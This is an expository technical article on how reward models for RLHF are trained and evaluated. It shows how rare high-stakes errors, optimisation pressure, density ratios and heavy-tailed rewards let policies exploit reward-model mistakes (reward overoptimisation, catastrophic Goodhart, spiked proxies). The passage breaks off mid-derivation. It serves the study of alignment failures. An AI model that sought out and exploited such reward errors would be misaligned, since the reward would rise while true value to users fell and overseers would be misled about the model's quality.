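# Loss functions for preference learning when rare errors carry most of the stakes

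## What does a preference learner minimise, and what does its average error leave out?

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people value from the choices they make between alternatives. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped produce the first ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training large language models. RLHF uses preference comparisons, each of which records that a judge preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these comparisons. The reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the reward. Developers then train a language model to write responses that get a high reward.

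Researchers usually judge a reward model by its average error, which weighs every mistake equally. This is harmless when mistakes are about equally bad, but it may not be when one prompt in ten thousand concerns a drug overdose and the rest concern the tone of an email.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to give marks on a consistent scale. To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and it sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

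P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of the preference equal the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, because only the differences matter.

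Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss that follows from this. Write Δ for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The log loss on that comparison is

−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on that comparison. If the preferred response leads by 2 (Δ = 2), the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 (Δ = −2), the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the slope of this loss in Δ always lies between −1 and 0. This limits how hard any one comparison can push the two rewards apart, and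 the limit is the same whether the judge was choosing between two jokes or two dosages.

Preference data seldom include anything that could increase the loss on a high-stakes error. Judges often record how strongly they prefer a response, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only the winner and the loser. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of preference as a margin in the loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

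Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected log loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of mismatches between the judges' true preference probabilities and those the reward model gives. The mismatch on each pair is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is weighted by how often the data compare that pair. If the true preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form and the reward model is flexible enough, the minimiser matches them on essentially every pair that the data cover. Otherwise training settles on the closest available approximation, with frequent pairs counting more towards closeness. A reward model of limited capacity will therefore tend to give up accuracy on rare pairs to gain it on common ones.

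Developers already partly set the frequencies. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had judges rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The team divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs so that longer rankings would not dominate.

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons that it orders as the judges did. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, a general-purpose set called UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. Models trained on the two datasets that emphasise safety scored lowest, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch with the general-purpose test. Accuracy always depends on which test cases the evaluators choose,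 and a test made of safety comparisons might well have ranked the four datasets differently.

Ranking accuracy is also coarser than the log loss, because it depends only on order. If three responses are truly worth 0, 1 and 100, a reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 still ranks them perfectly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that any strictly increasing distortion of the true reward leaves the ranking error unchanged. This is one reason ranking error alone cannot bound regret, the true value lost by using the trained policy instead of the best available one.

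The policy is the model that writes the responses. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, a language model that can already follow instructions, and training adjusts it to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

At each step the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. A larger β strengthens this penalty, which limits how far the policy can move to increase its reward. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in this later stage. Judges do not normally score the new answers during this stage, so training uses the reward model's scores instead.

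### What a learning guarantee covers

Learning theory offers a reason to trust a model that did well on a sample. In the standard form, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) set out in *Understanding Machine Learning*, the learner draws independent examples from a fixed distribution and picks a model h from some class of candidates. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With enough examples, the chance is at least 1 − δ that

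expected loss of h ≤ lowest expected loss in the class + ε.

For a finite class of N candidates and a loss between 0 and 1, 2 log(2N/δ)/ε² independent examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the candidate with the lowest average training loss has an expected loss within ε of the best in the class. With a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that is about 382,000 examples. Ackermann and colleagues prove a corresponding result for reward models. As long as rewards stay within fixed bounds, the gap in expected log loss between the fitted reward model and the best in its class shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

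This result is strong because it holds for any distribution, but it is also narrow. The comparison is with the best candidate in the class, which may itself be poor. The expected error is measured only over the distribution that supplied the examples. The errors can also be concentrated anywhere in that distribution, so a learner with a 1% error rate could be wrong on every case in a group that makes up 1% of the data or less.

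### A more accurate model that costs a hundred times as much

Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons. Misjudging any of the 99,990 ordinary ones does 1 unit of harm, while misjudging any of the other ten does 100,000 units. Two reward models perform as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 99,990 ordinary comparisons | about 5,000 (5%) | about 1,000 (1%) |
| Errors on the 10 costly comparisons | 0 | 5 |
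| Ranking accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Total cost | about 5,000 | about 501,000 |

A team that selects on ranking accuracy picks model B, even though the total stakes of its errors are about a hundred times those of model A's. Even if model A misjudged every ordinary comparison, which would lower its accuracy to 0.01%, the total stakes of its errors would be 99,990, a fifth of model B's.

The errors would barely affect the log loss either. If model B gets each of its five high-stakes comparisons wrong by a reward gap of 2, they add 10.6 to a sum over 100,000 terms, or about 0.0001 to the average. A change that small can't be distinguished from the random variation between training runs.

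Which model is better depends on how much worse a serious error is than an ordinary one. Model B makes about 4,000 fewer ordinary errors but makes five serious ones, so the two models break even when a serious error is as bad as about 800 ordinary ones. Below that ratio, the more accurate model is the better choice, and for many uses of preference learning, such as the tone of emails, nobody has reason to think the ratio is anywhere near 800.

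### Four ways the average can mislead

The most obvious fault in the example is that accuracy counts errors but ignores error cost, the harm that follows from a particular mistake. An average still works if the team averages costs instead of errors. Model A's expected cost is 0.05 per comparison and model B's is 5.01, so the team would correctly choose A. The textbook guarantee still applies, because it holds for any bounded loss function, including a cost-weighted loss that multiplies each example's term by the cost of getting it wrong.

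Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the number of examples sufficient for learning grows with the square of the loss's range. Widening the range from 1 to 100,000 at a fixed tolerance therefore multiplies that number by ten billion. This is a worst case over all distributions, and real requirements are smaller but still large. Under model B, for example, the loss on a random comparison has a standard deviation of about 707, so estimating the mean loss to within a standard error of 1 takes about half a million labelled comparisons.

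Weighting errors by their stakes does not fix a separate problem, which is that the average is taken over responses the reference policy wrote. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so its responses drift away from the ones judges compared. Ackermann and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons, reward training converges on the parameters that are best for the reference policy's responses. After a few updates, training requires the parameters that are best for the current policy's responses, and the two sets generally coincide only at the first update. Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, which seems safe for language. In practice, the reward keeps rising while the quality that people perceive stalls or falls. The penalty for leaving the reference policy slows the drift but does not correct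 the reward model.

The errors that matter here are in the high-reward tail, the small set of outputs that the reward model scores highest. They need not involve high stakes. A reward model that overrates long answers will misjudge answers in that tail even when the request is for a soup recipe. Whether the trained policy then produces bad outcomes depends on how far training moves it and in which direction.

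The high-stakes comparisons in the example are also scarce, occurring once in 10,000. A test set of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, and a team using such a set would see model B comfortably ahead with no sign of a problem. These comparisons are just as scarce in training data, and no weight on errors, however large, can help with a kind of case that the sample lacks. Searching for such cases also has limits. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of harmful rare events, and that the space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly for them.

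Finally, an average lets good results make up for bad ones, which assumes that the good results still arrive. A useful system might offset Model B's 501,000 over the following year. But a mistake that kills a patient, or disables the people who would have corrected it, can't be offset in this way, even if the loss function assigns it a very large loss.

### Low stakes and high stakes

How much this last fault matters depends on the stakes. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) defines stakes as low when no small group of decisions matters much by itself, and what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

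When no single decision matters much, even drift is tolerable. If the inputs change, the system does badly until its developers gather data on the new inputs and retrain it, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Nobody has to foresee the tricky cases, because the system can learn from them as they come up.

Formally, let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can change the total value, and k the number of decisions made before new data can affect behaviour. The low-stakes goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

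We can apply this bound to the earlier example by treating each comparison as a live decision and setting both k and the constant to 1. If all 100,000 decisions were ordinary, ρ would be 1 and the permitted shortfall would be about 316, which is excellent. With the ten high-stakes decisions included, ρ is 100,000 and the permitted shortfall is about 32 million. Getting every decision wrong would produce a shortfall of only 1.1 million, so the bound rules nothing out. It excludes total failure only after about 83 million decisions, or 83 trillion if retraining lags by a thousand decisions. A mistake that is high-stakes for a small or slowly updated system can therefore be low-stakes for a very large one that is updated quickly.

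Even when the stakes are low, the √T rate may not hold for neural networks, because it is a theorem for convex losses and theirs are not convex. Christiano expects, but does not prove, that something similar holds for them, and he calls the experiments known at the time broadly consistent with this. Low stakes also don't guarantee safety, because if people cannot understand what a system is doing, their situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which matters much alone. Retraining helps only if the feedback distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

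High-stakes settings are those where the retraining argument fails, because the damage before the next update is large compared with everything at stake or includes the loss of the ability to update. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview, Ziegler, who then led work on adversarial training at Redwood Research, followed Christiano in dividing alignment into two problems: people struggle to judge what a capable system does, and such a system could cause irrecoverable harm in a small number of actions. Ziegler argued that solving the first would not solve the second. Consulting even a perfect judge on every decision in deployment may be impractical, so the system has to make the right decision always, or very nearly always, without one.

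## Does a low average error make a learned reward safe to optimise?

When a judge can't review every decision, a reward model takes the judge's place, and the policy learns the model's mistakes. Whether a low average error makes the reward safe to optimise depends on how much training changes the mix of outputs. A small average error keeps regret small if no output becomes much more likely than it was in the data, but it guarantees very little if training can make a rare output common.

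### From average error to regret

Take a single prompt. Let v(y) be the true value of a response y and r(y) its learned reward. Write π_ref for the reference policy, which wrote the responses that judges compared, π* for the best available policy and π for the trained one. Suppose that training works perfectly, so no available policy has a higher average learned reward than π. Regret is the average of v under π* minus its average under π. Adding and subtracting r gives

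regret = E_π*[v − r] + (E_π*[r] − E_π[r]) + E_π[r − v].

The middle term is at most zero, because π has the highest average learned reward. That leaves

regret ≤ E_π*|r − v| + E_π|r − v|.

So regret is at most the reward error averaged under the best policy plus the reward error averaged under the trained policy. Developers seldom have either number. Nobody knows π*, and measuring the error under π takes fresh judgements of its outputs. What they can estimate is ε, the average error under π_ref. The density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) links the two, since averaging an error under π is the same as averaging it under π_ref with each response weighted by its ratio. If no ratio exceeds D for either policy, each term is at most Dε, and

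regret ≤ 2Dε.

Adding a constant to every learned reward changes nothing here, so ε can be the smallest average error that any constant shift achieves. With a KL penalty of strength β, the trained policy's learned reward can fall short of π*'s by up to β × KL(π* ‖ π_ref), so that amount is added to the right-hand side. Because ε is an error in the reward itself, high ranking accuracy does not guarantee a small ε.

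Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. If D is 5, regret is at most 0.1, which is a useful guarantee. If D is 50, the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1.

Some methods keep D small by construction. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A response can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so its density ratio is at most N. The same bound applies to a perfect judge choosing among the same draws, and the judge's choices would have no higher learned reward on average. By the argument above, the average true value of best-of-4 with an ε of 0.01 is therefore at most 0.08 below the judge's.

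Reinforcement learning has no such cap. A language model writes a response one token (a short chunk of text) at a time, and the ratios multiply across tokens. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 190 million times as likely.

The KL penalty doesn't cap D either. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the trained policy's outputs, and logarithms grow slowly. At a KL of 1 (in natural-log units), a response that the reference policy writes one time in a million can rise to 9.5% of the trained policy's output, which is a density ratio of 95,000. At a KL of 10, it can rise to 76%.

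### Is the bound just pessimistic?

A bound that depends on the single largest ratio might look too harsh, since one odd response could spoil it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a gentler quantity: A, the density ratio averaged over the policy's own outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_π|r − v| ≤ ε₂ × √A,

where ε₂ is the root-mean-square reward error under π_ref.

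They also proved that some dependence on A is unavoidable. For any alignment method and any A from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a true value function and a learned reward with error ε₂ for which the method falls at least ¼ε₂√A short of some policy whose average density ratio is at most A. If ε₂ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and A is 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A better optimiser can't avoid this, because the learned reward doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the good rare responses from the bad ones.

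Huang and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples in best-of-N raises the chance of drawing a good response, but also of drawing a badly overrated one. They constructed cases in which regret grows roughly as ε₂√N. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the learned reward of the chosen answers stayed high.

### What large costs demand

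The calculation so far puts all values between 0 and 1. If a few mistakes can do far more harm than the rest, even the average error measured before optimisation becomes hard to use.

Let p be the share of cases that the reward model gets wrong, and let C be the most harm that one mistake can do. If we know p but not which cases the model gets wrong, the expected harm per case could be as high as pC, because every mistake could be of the most harmful kind. In the earlier example, model A had an expected harm of 0.05 per comparison, and C was 100,000. To guarantee that figure from the error rate alone, p could be no higher than 0.05/100,000, or one mistake in two million cases.

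To confirm such a rate with 95% confidence, a team would need about six million test cases without an error. Learning to that standard takes more data. With a million candidate models, about 37 million examples would be enough to give a 99% probability that every candidate with a higher error rate makes at least one mistake on them. The number of examples grows in proportion to C, rather than to C squared as in the general guarantee, but this result helps only if some candidate makes no mistakes. That is unrealistic for human preferences, because judges disagree with each other.

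Many of the disputed pairs are probably near-ties, where a mistake does little harm. Knowing which comparisons are high-stakes makes the accuracy requirement far less strict. In the earlier example, they make up one comparison in 10,000, so an error rate of 0.5% on them keeps their contribution at 0.05. That is an ordinary engineering target, but a model's overall error rate doesn't show whether the model has met it.

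Optimising against the learned reward means the error rate must be even lower. If training can make misjudged responses up to D times more likely, the worst-case expected cost is pCD, where p is the error rate before optimisation and C is the cost of each error. With C = 100,000 and D = 100, keeping the expected cost below 0.05 requires p to be below one in 200 million.

### Three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which the reference policy has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities, which Gans defines as the probability that each is acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the third output has a lot of, so the outputs receive rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

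This reward looks good on the reference policy's own outputs, where it is positively correlated with true quality. If judges always preferred the better of two different outputs, the reward's ranking would match theirs in 92% of comparisons, because the third output rarely comes up. Its average error is 0.086 after the best constant shift.

The policy that maximises learned reward minus the KL penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

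π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The table shows the result of this formula next to the regret bound, which includes the term for the KL penalty. Regret in this example cannot exceed 0.5.

| β | Share of the worst output | Average true quality | Largest density ratio | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 2% | 0.74 | 1 | – |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 | 1.9 | 0.41 |
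| 0.035 | 7% | 0.86 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 | 12 | 1.17 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 | 35 | 3.13 |

Moderate optimisation raises quality from 0.74 to 0.86 as the policy shifts from the mediocre second output to the first. Below a β of about 0.03, the policy starts to replace the best output with the worst, and below about 0.008 it does worse than with no training. As β approaches zero, it produces only the third output, which has a quality of 0.4.

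How low β can go before training does harm depends on the gap between the two highest rewards, which is 0.02 here. Training makes the worst output exp(0.02/β) times likelier relative to the best one, which is a factor of 1.2 at a β of 0.1 and 55 at a β of 0.005. If the gap were 0.2, a β of about 0.09 would already make the policy worse than it would be with no training. The gaps vary from prompt to prompt, and developers don't know them in advance.

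The result depends on the error in the learned reward. Gans proves that if the learned reward equalled true quality, this kind of training would never lower average quality, however small β became. The formula describes the exact optimum, but real training may stop well short of it because gradient methods barely move towards outputs that the reference policy almost never produces.

### Catastrophe from one wrong state

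Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study a general version of Gans's limiting case of unlimited optimisation in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They ask which tests of a learned value function would rule out disaster if an agent then optimised the world for it without limit.

They define an optimiser by how it changes a probability distribution over states of the world. It takes a target function g, a starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability, and a number k for optimising power. At k = 0, it leaves the distribution unchanged. As k grows, the average of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, all the probability moves to states where g is arbitrarily close to its highest value. One example multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × g), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the formula from the three-output example,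 with k in place of 1/β.

A proxy g is catastrophic for the human value function f if optimising g drives the average of f down to its lowest possible value for every optimiser and every starting distribution. A proxy that does this under only some optimisers does not count.

Their first setting has finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only that the proxy g differs from f on at most a given share of states. If f is not constant and humans regard no state as perfect (none has the value 1), Theorem 4.1 shows that a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee exactly when the permitted share is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. This is enough to allow an error on one state. The proof constructs a proxy that matches f everywhere except at the worst state, which it gives the value 1. Every optimiser of this proxy then chooses the worst state,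 because no other state has a value that high.

One illustration is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and collide. If a proxy agrees on the first three settings but gives the collision a value of 1, it is right about 75% of the settings, yet optimising it makes the trains collide. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and optimising a proxy that is wrong about only one of them could still lead to a collision.

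The more perfect states there are, meaning states that humans value at 1, the higher the error rate a catastrophic proxy needs. If f takes at least three different values, Theorem 4.2 puts the threshold at (m + 1)/|X|, where m is the number of perfect states. A catastrophic proxy has to undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst state, because otherwise some optimiser could choose a perfect one. If a tenth of all states were perfect, no proxy with an error rate of 10% or less could be catastrophic in this strict sense. But a proxy with so low an error rate could still rate a terrible state as highly as the perfect ones, and the outcome would then depend on the choice of optimiser.

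In their continuous setting, states are points in a cube of any dimension, and the true function f and the proxy g are both continuous and reach both 0 and 1. The test requires g to be within a tolerance of f except on a region with small probability. However small the tolerance and the probability, some catastrophic proxy passes. To build one, they add a thin spike to f at its lowest point. Making the spike thinner lowers the chance that a random test lands on it, but does not make an optimiser any less likely to choose it.

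The density-ratio bound explains this. Concentrating the distribution on a region that had probability q requires a density ratio of at least 1/q. As the error spike gets thinner, the average error shrinks, but the ratio that unlimited optimisation can reach grows at least as fast, so their product doesn't go to zero.

Cross and colleagues prove that spiked proxies exist, but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. They call the spiked proxy unnatural and expect that most natural proxies would serve people well under a strict test. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the functions that training produces. The obvious candidate favours simple functions, but its probabilities depend on the programming language used to define simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can give a particular function almost any probability. The results also concern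 infinite optimising power, which no system has. They still show that an error rate, however low, does not by itself guarantee safety.

A small bound on the largest error would guarantee low regret. If r is within α of v for every output, both terms of the regret bound are at most α, so regret is at most 2α however hard r is optimised. But checking such a bound requires finding the worst error over all outputs, and a single narrow spike in the error can change that maximum while leaving almost every test result unchanged.

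Guaranteeing that an agent has all the right goals is not enough either. Cross and colleagues consider an agent whose objective includes everything humans care about, each in the right direction, but possibly with different weights. Such an agent never passes up a chance to improve one goal without worsening another, but it can still choose the extreme that humans like least among the efficient options. In their example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

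### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers limit optimisation, usually with a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its protection depends on how the errors are distributed. They write the learned reward as true value plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so.

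If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. They do this by getting enormous rewards very occasionally. Suppose the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Changing it to get a reward above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average by at least about 10, with a KL of about 0.15. Getting a reward above a million in one in 100,000 cases gives the same gain with a KL of about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−t), both policies have a KL of about 10, so making the high rewards rarer and larger does not reduce the KL.

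When errors make the reward heavy-tailed, such a policy can earn extra reward without gaining any true value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use "catastrophic" to mean that the policy ends up no better than the reference policy. This is weaker than Cross and colleagues' definition, which requires the policy to reach the worst possible state.

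By contrast, they proved that if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This result depends heavily on independence. In one case they describe, true value follows a normal distribution, and the reward is accurate for unusual responses but noisy for ordinary ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet selecting for a very high reward picks out ordinary responses whose errors happen to raise their reward, and the expected true value falls back to that of an average response.

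Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though the result for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring ones were only about 1.9 above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write them. A policy that produced such a sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model.

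Those models are now old, but newer evidence is similar. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that widely used open reward models still often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. To study the dangerous heavy-tailed case, they had to create it by raising a learned reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. They trained a small language model on this modified reward and graded the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under a KL penalty, the grades rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

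Raising a reward to a power in this way does not change its ranking accuracy, but training on the transformed reward leads to a different policy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Rényi penalty, which averages a power of the density ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. At order 2, the penalty is the logarithm of A, the average density ratio in Huang and colleagues' bound. Under this penalty, grades typically rose and then levelled off. The supporting theorem shows that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the learned reward can rise, for a broad family of tails that includes many heavy ones. It doesn't show that true value rises too. The evidence for that comes from the experiment, which used another reward model in place of human judgement.

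Even light tails don't make optimisation safe. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) ran best-of-N on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers, using three language models and four reward models. As N rose to 1,024, accuracy typically improved and then declined while the learned reward kept climbing. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so stretching or compressing the tail would not have changed its choices. The decline must come from wrong answers that the reward models ranked highest.

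Hsu and colleagues also measured reward tails separately for each of 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. Their rewards are bounded, so they use these terms differently, with a heavy tail meaning that many responses score near the maximum. Their measurements don't contradict the earlier ones, but they suggest that a single overall test of a reward model's tail can hide large differences between prompts.

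### Assumptions that rescue the average

The most direct remedy is to cap the density ratio. Under a cap of D, a policy can at worst concentrate on the worst 1/D of the errors, so its average error is at most the mean error in that fraction, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Best-of-N with a small N imposes such a cap. A softer alternative is to penalise the average ratio. Huang and colleagues proved that a method based on such a penalty matches their lower bound up to a constant factor, and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The ideal strength of the penalty depends on A and ε₂, which developers don't know.

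The average also works when costs are bounded and C is small enough for pCD to be tolerable. These limits must hold for the real costs. Clipping the learned reward to a fixed range prevents the runaway that Kwa and colleagues describe, but it does not reduce the harm. Their example is a trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A medical assistant trained on a clipped reward could likewise treat a fatal dose as no worse than an unhelpful answer.

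Finally, developers can limit the optimisation itself by keeping β large or stopping early. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. In the three-output example, stopping at a β of 0.035 would have given the best result possible with this kind of training. Finding that point requires measuring true quality during training, and a sample of ordinary prompts may not reveal when quality starts to fall on the rare, high-stakes ones.

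All of these limits on optimisation sacrifice some improvement when the reward model is right. Hsu and colleagues found that the cautious selection rule based on Huang and colleagues' penalty avoided the decline but stopped improving early, and so missed gains where the reward model was reliable. A density-ratio cap of 100 limits a one-in-a-million answer to a probability of one in 10,000, whether the answer is disastrous or brilliant.

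## Which reward errors do the damage when a policy is trained?

Two reward models with the same average error and ranking accuracy can still produce very different policies, because some errors change the trained policy far more than others. How much an error matters depends on which outputs it affects and how long training runs.

### Errors near the top of the scale

The exponential formula from the three-output example raises the probability of an output with a high learned reward, whether or not the output is good. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to work out which reward errors matter most.

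The analysis assumes that, for each prompt, the true rewards of the reference policy's outputs are uniform between 0 and 1, so an output's true reward is its percentile rank. It also assumes that the learned reward depends only on the true reward and has the same uniform distribution. Errors can then move outputs up or down the ranking but cannot change the scale of the rewards.

Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 shows that the KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on β, whatever the errors are. The average true reward after training is

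∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where f turns true rewards into learned ones, so f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an output that the reward model scores u. This is a weighted average, and the weight grows exponentially with the score. At a β of 0.1, the tenth of outputs with the highest scores gets 63% of the weight, and the tenth with the lowest scores gets 0.008%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared a reward that reverses the order of the best c% of outputs with one that reverses the worst c%. With the best outputs reversed, the win rate can look acceptable while the policy stays close to the reference, but it collapses as the KL divergence from the reference grows. Reversing the worst outputs does almost no harm. A reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon approaches the best achievable win rate, and the researchers concluded that telling excellent outputs apart is enough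 to guide training.

That conclusion holds only if bad outputs don't get top scores. The reversals meet this condition because each one reorders outputs only within its own region, so it never gives a terrible output a high score. Theorem 1 also covers errors that do give terrible outputs high scores. The table applies the theorem's formula to three errors that all have an average error of 0.005 and a ranking accuracy of 99.0%.

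| Error in the learned reward | True reward at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 | At β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Worst 10% in reverse order | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| Best 0.25% and worst 0.25% swapped | 0.875 | 0.769 | 0.083 |

Reversing the order of the best 10% of outputs lowers the policy's true reward by at most 0.1, because the policy still produces an output from the top tenth. Swapping the top 0.25% of outputs with the bottom 0.25% ruins the policy once optimisation is strong enough, much as the thin spike described by Cross and colleagues does. The reward model needs to be accurate among the outputs it scores highest, including any bad outputs it has wrongly scored that high.

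### Better rewards for strong answers

The reference policy rarely writes excellent answers, so comparisons between two of them are scarce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took such answers from stronger models and used them to improve rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that a response meets.

GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from each prompt alone. The researchers then showed it pairs of responses and asked for criteria that would separate them. In one medical case, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added the criterion that a response should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

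They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the rubrics and used GPT-4.1 to compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model built on the same base. Before training, the base model won 10.8% of the comparisons on health questions. The table gives its win rate after training and the accuracy of the rubrics on pairs of answers from the stronger model and from the base model. Ties count as errors, so accuracy can be below 50%.

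| Rubrics refined with | Win rate on health | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (initial rubrics) | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs of great and diverse answers | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

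The second and third rows test the theory best. Moving from a good pair to a great one made the rubrics more accurate on strong answers and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and the policy improved. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because diversity raised the win rate even though accuracy on strong answers fell slightly.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and served as the judge. The researchers used one model for both roles so that a mismatch between them would not confuse the results, but some of the gain could therefore come from learning GPT-4.1's preferences. However, scores also rose on an outside check, HealthBench, which uses criteria curated by experts. They went from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the last set.

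### When more samples make selection worse

Best-of-N sampling depends even more directly on the top of the scale, because it keeps only the highest-scored draw. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies the method on problems whose answers can be checked, where it succeeds only if the highest-scored right answer outscores the highest-scored wrong one. With two draws, selection helps if right answers usually outscore wrong ones, but with thousands, the result depends on how high the top scores in each group are.

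Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n normal draws lies near μ + σ√(2 ln n). If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, selection first helps and then hurts. The wrong answers catch up when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n).

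Solving for n gives the turnover point

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

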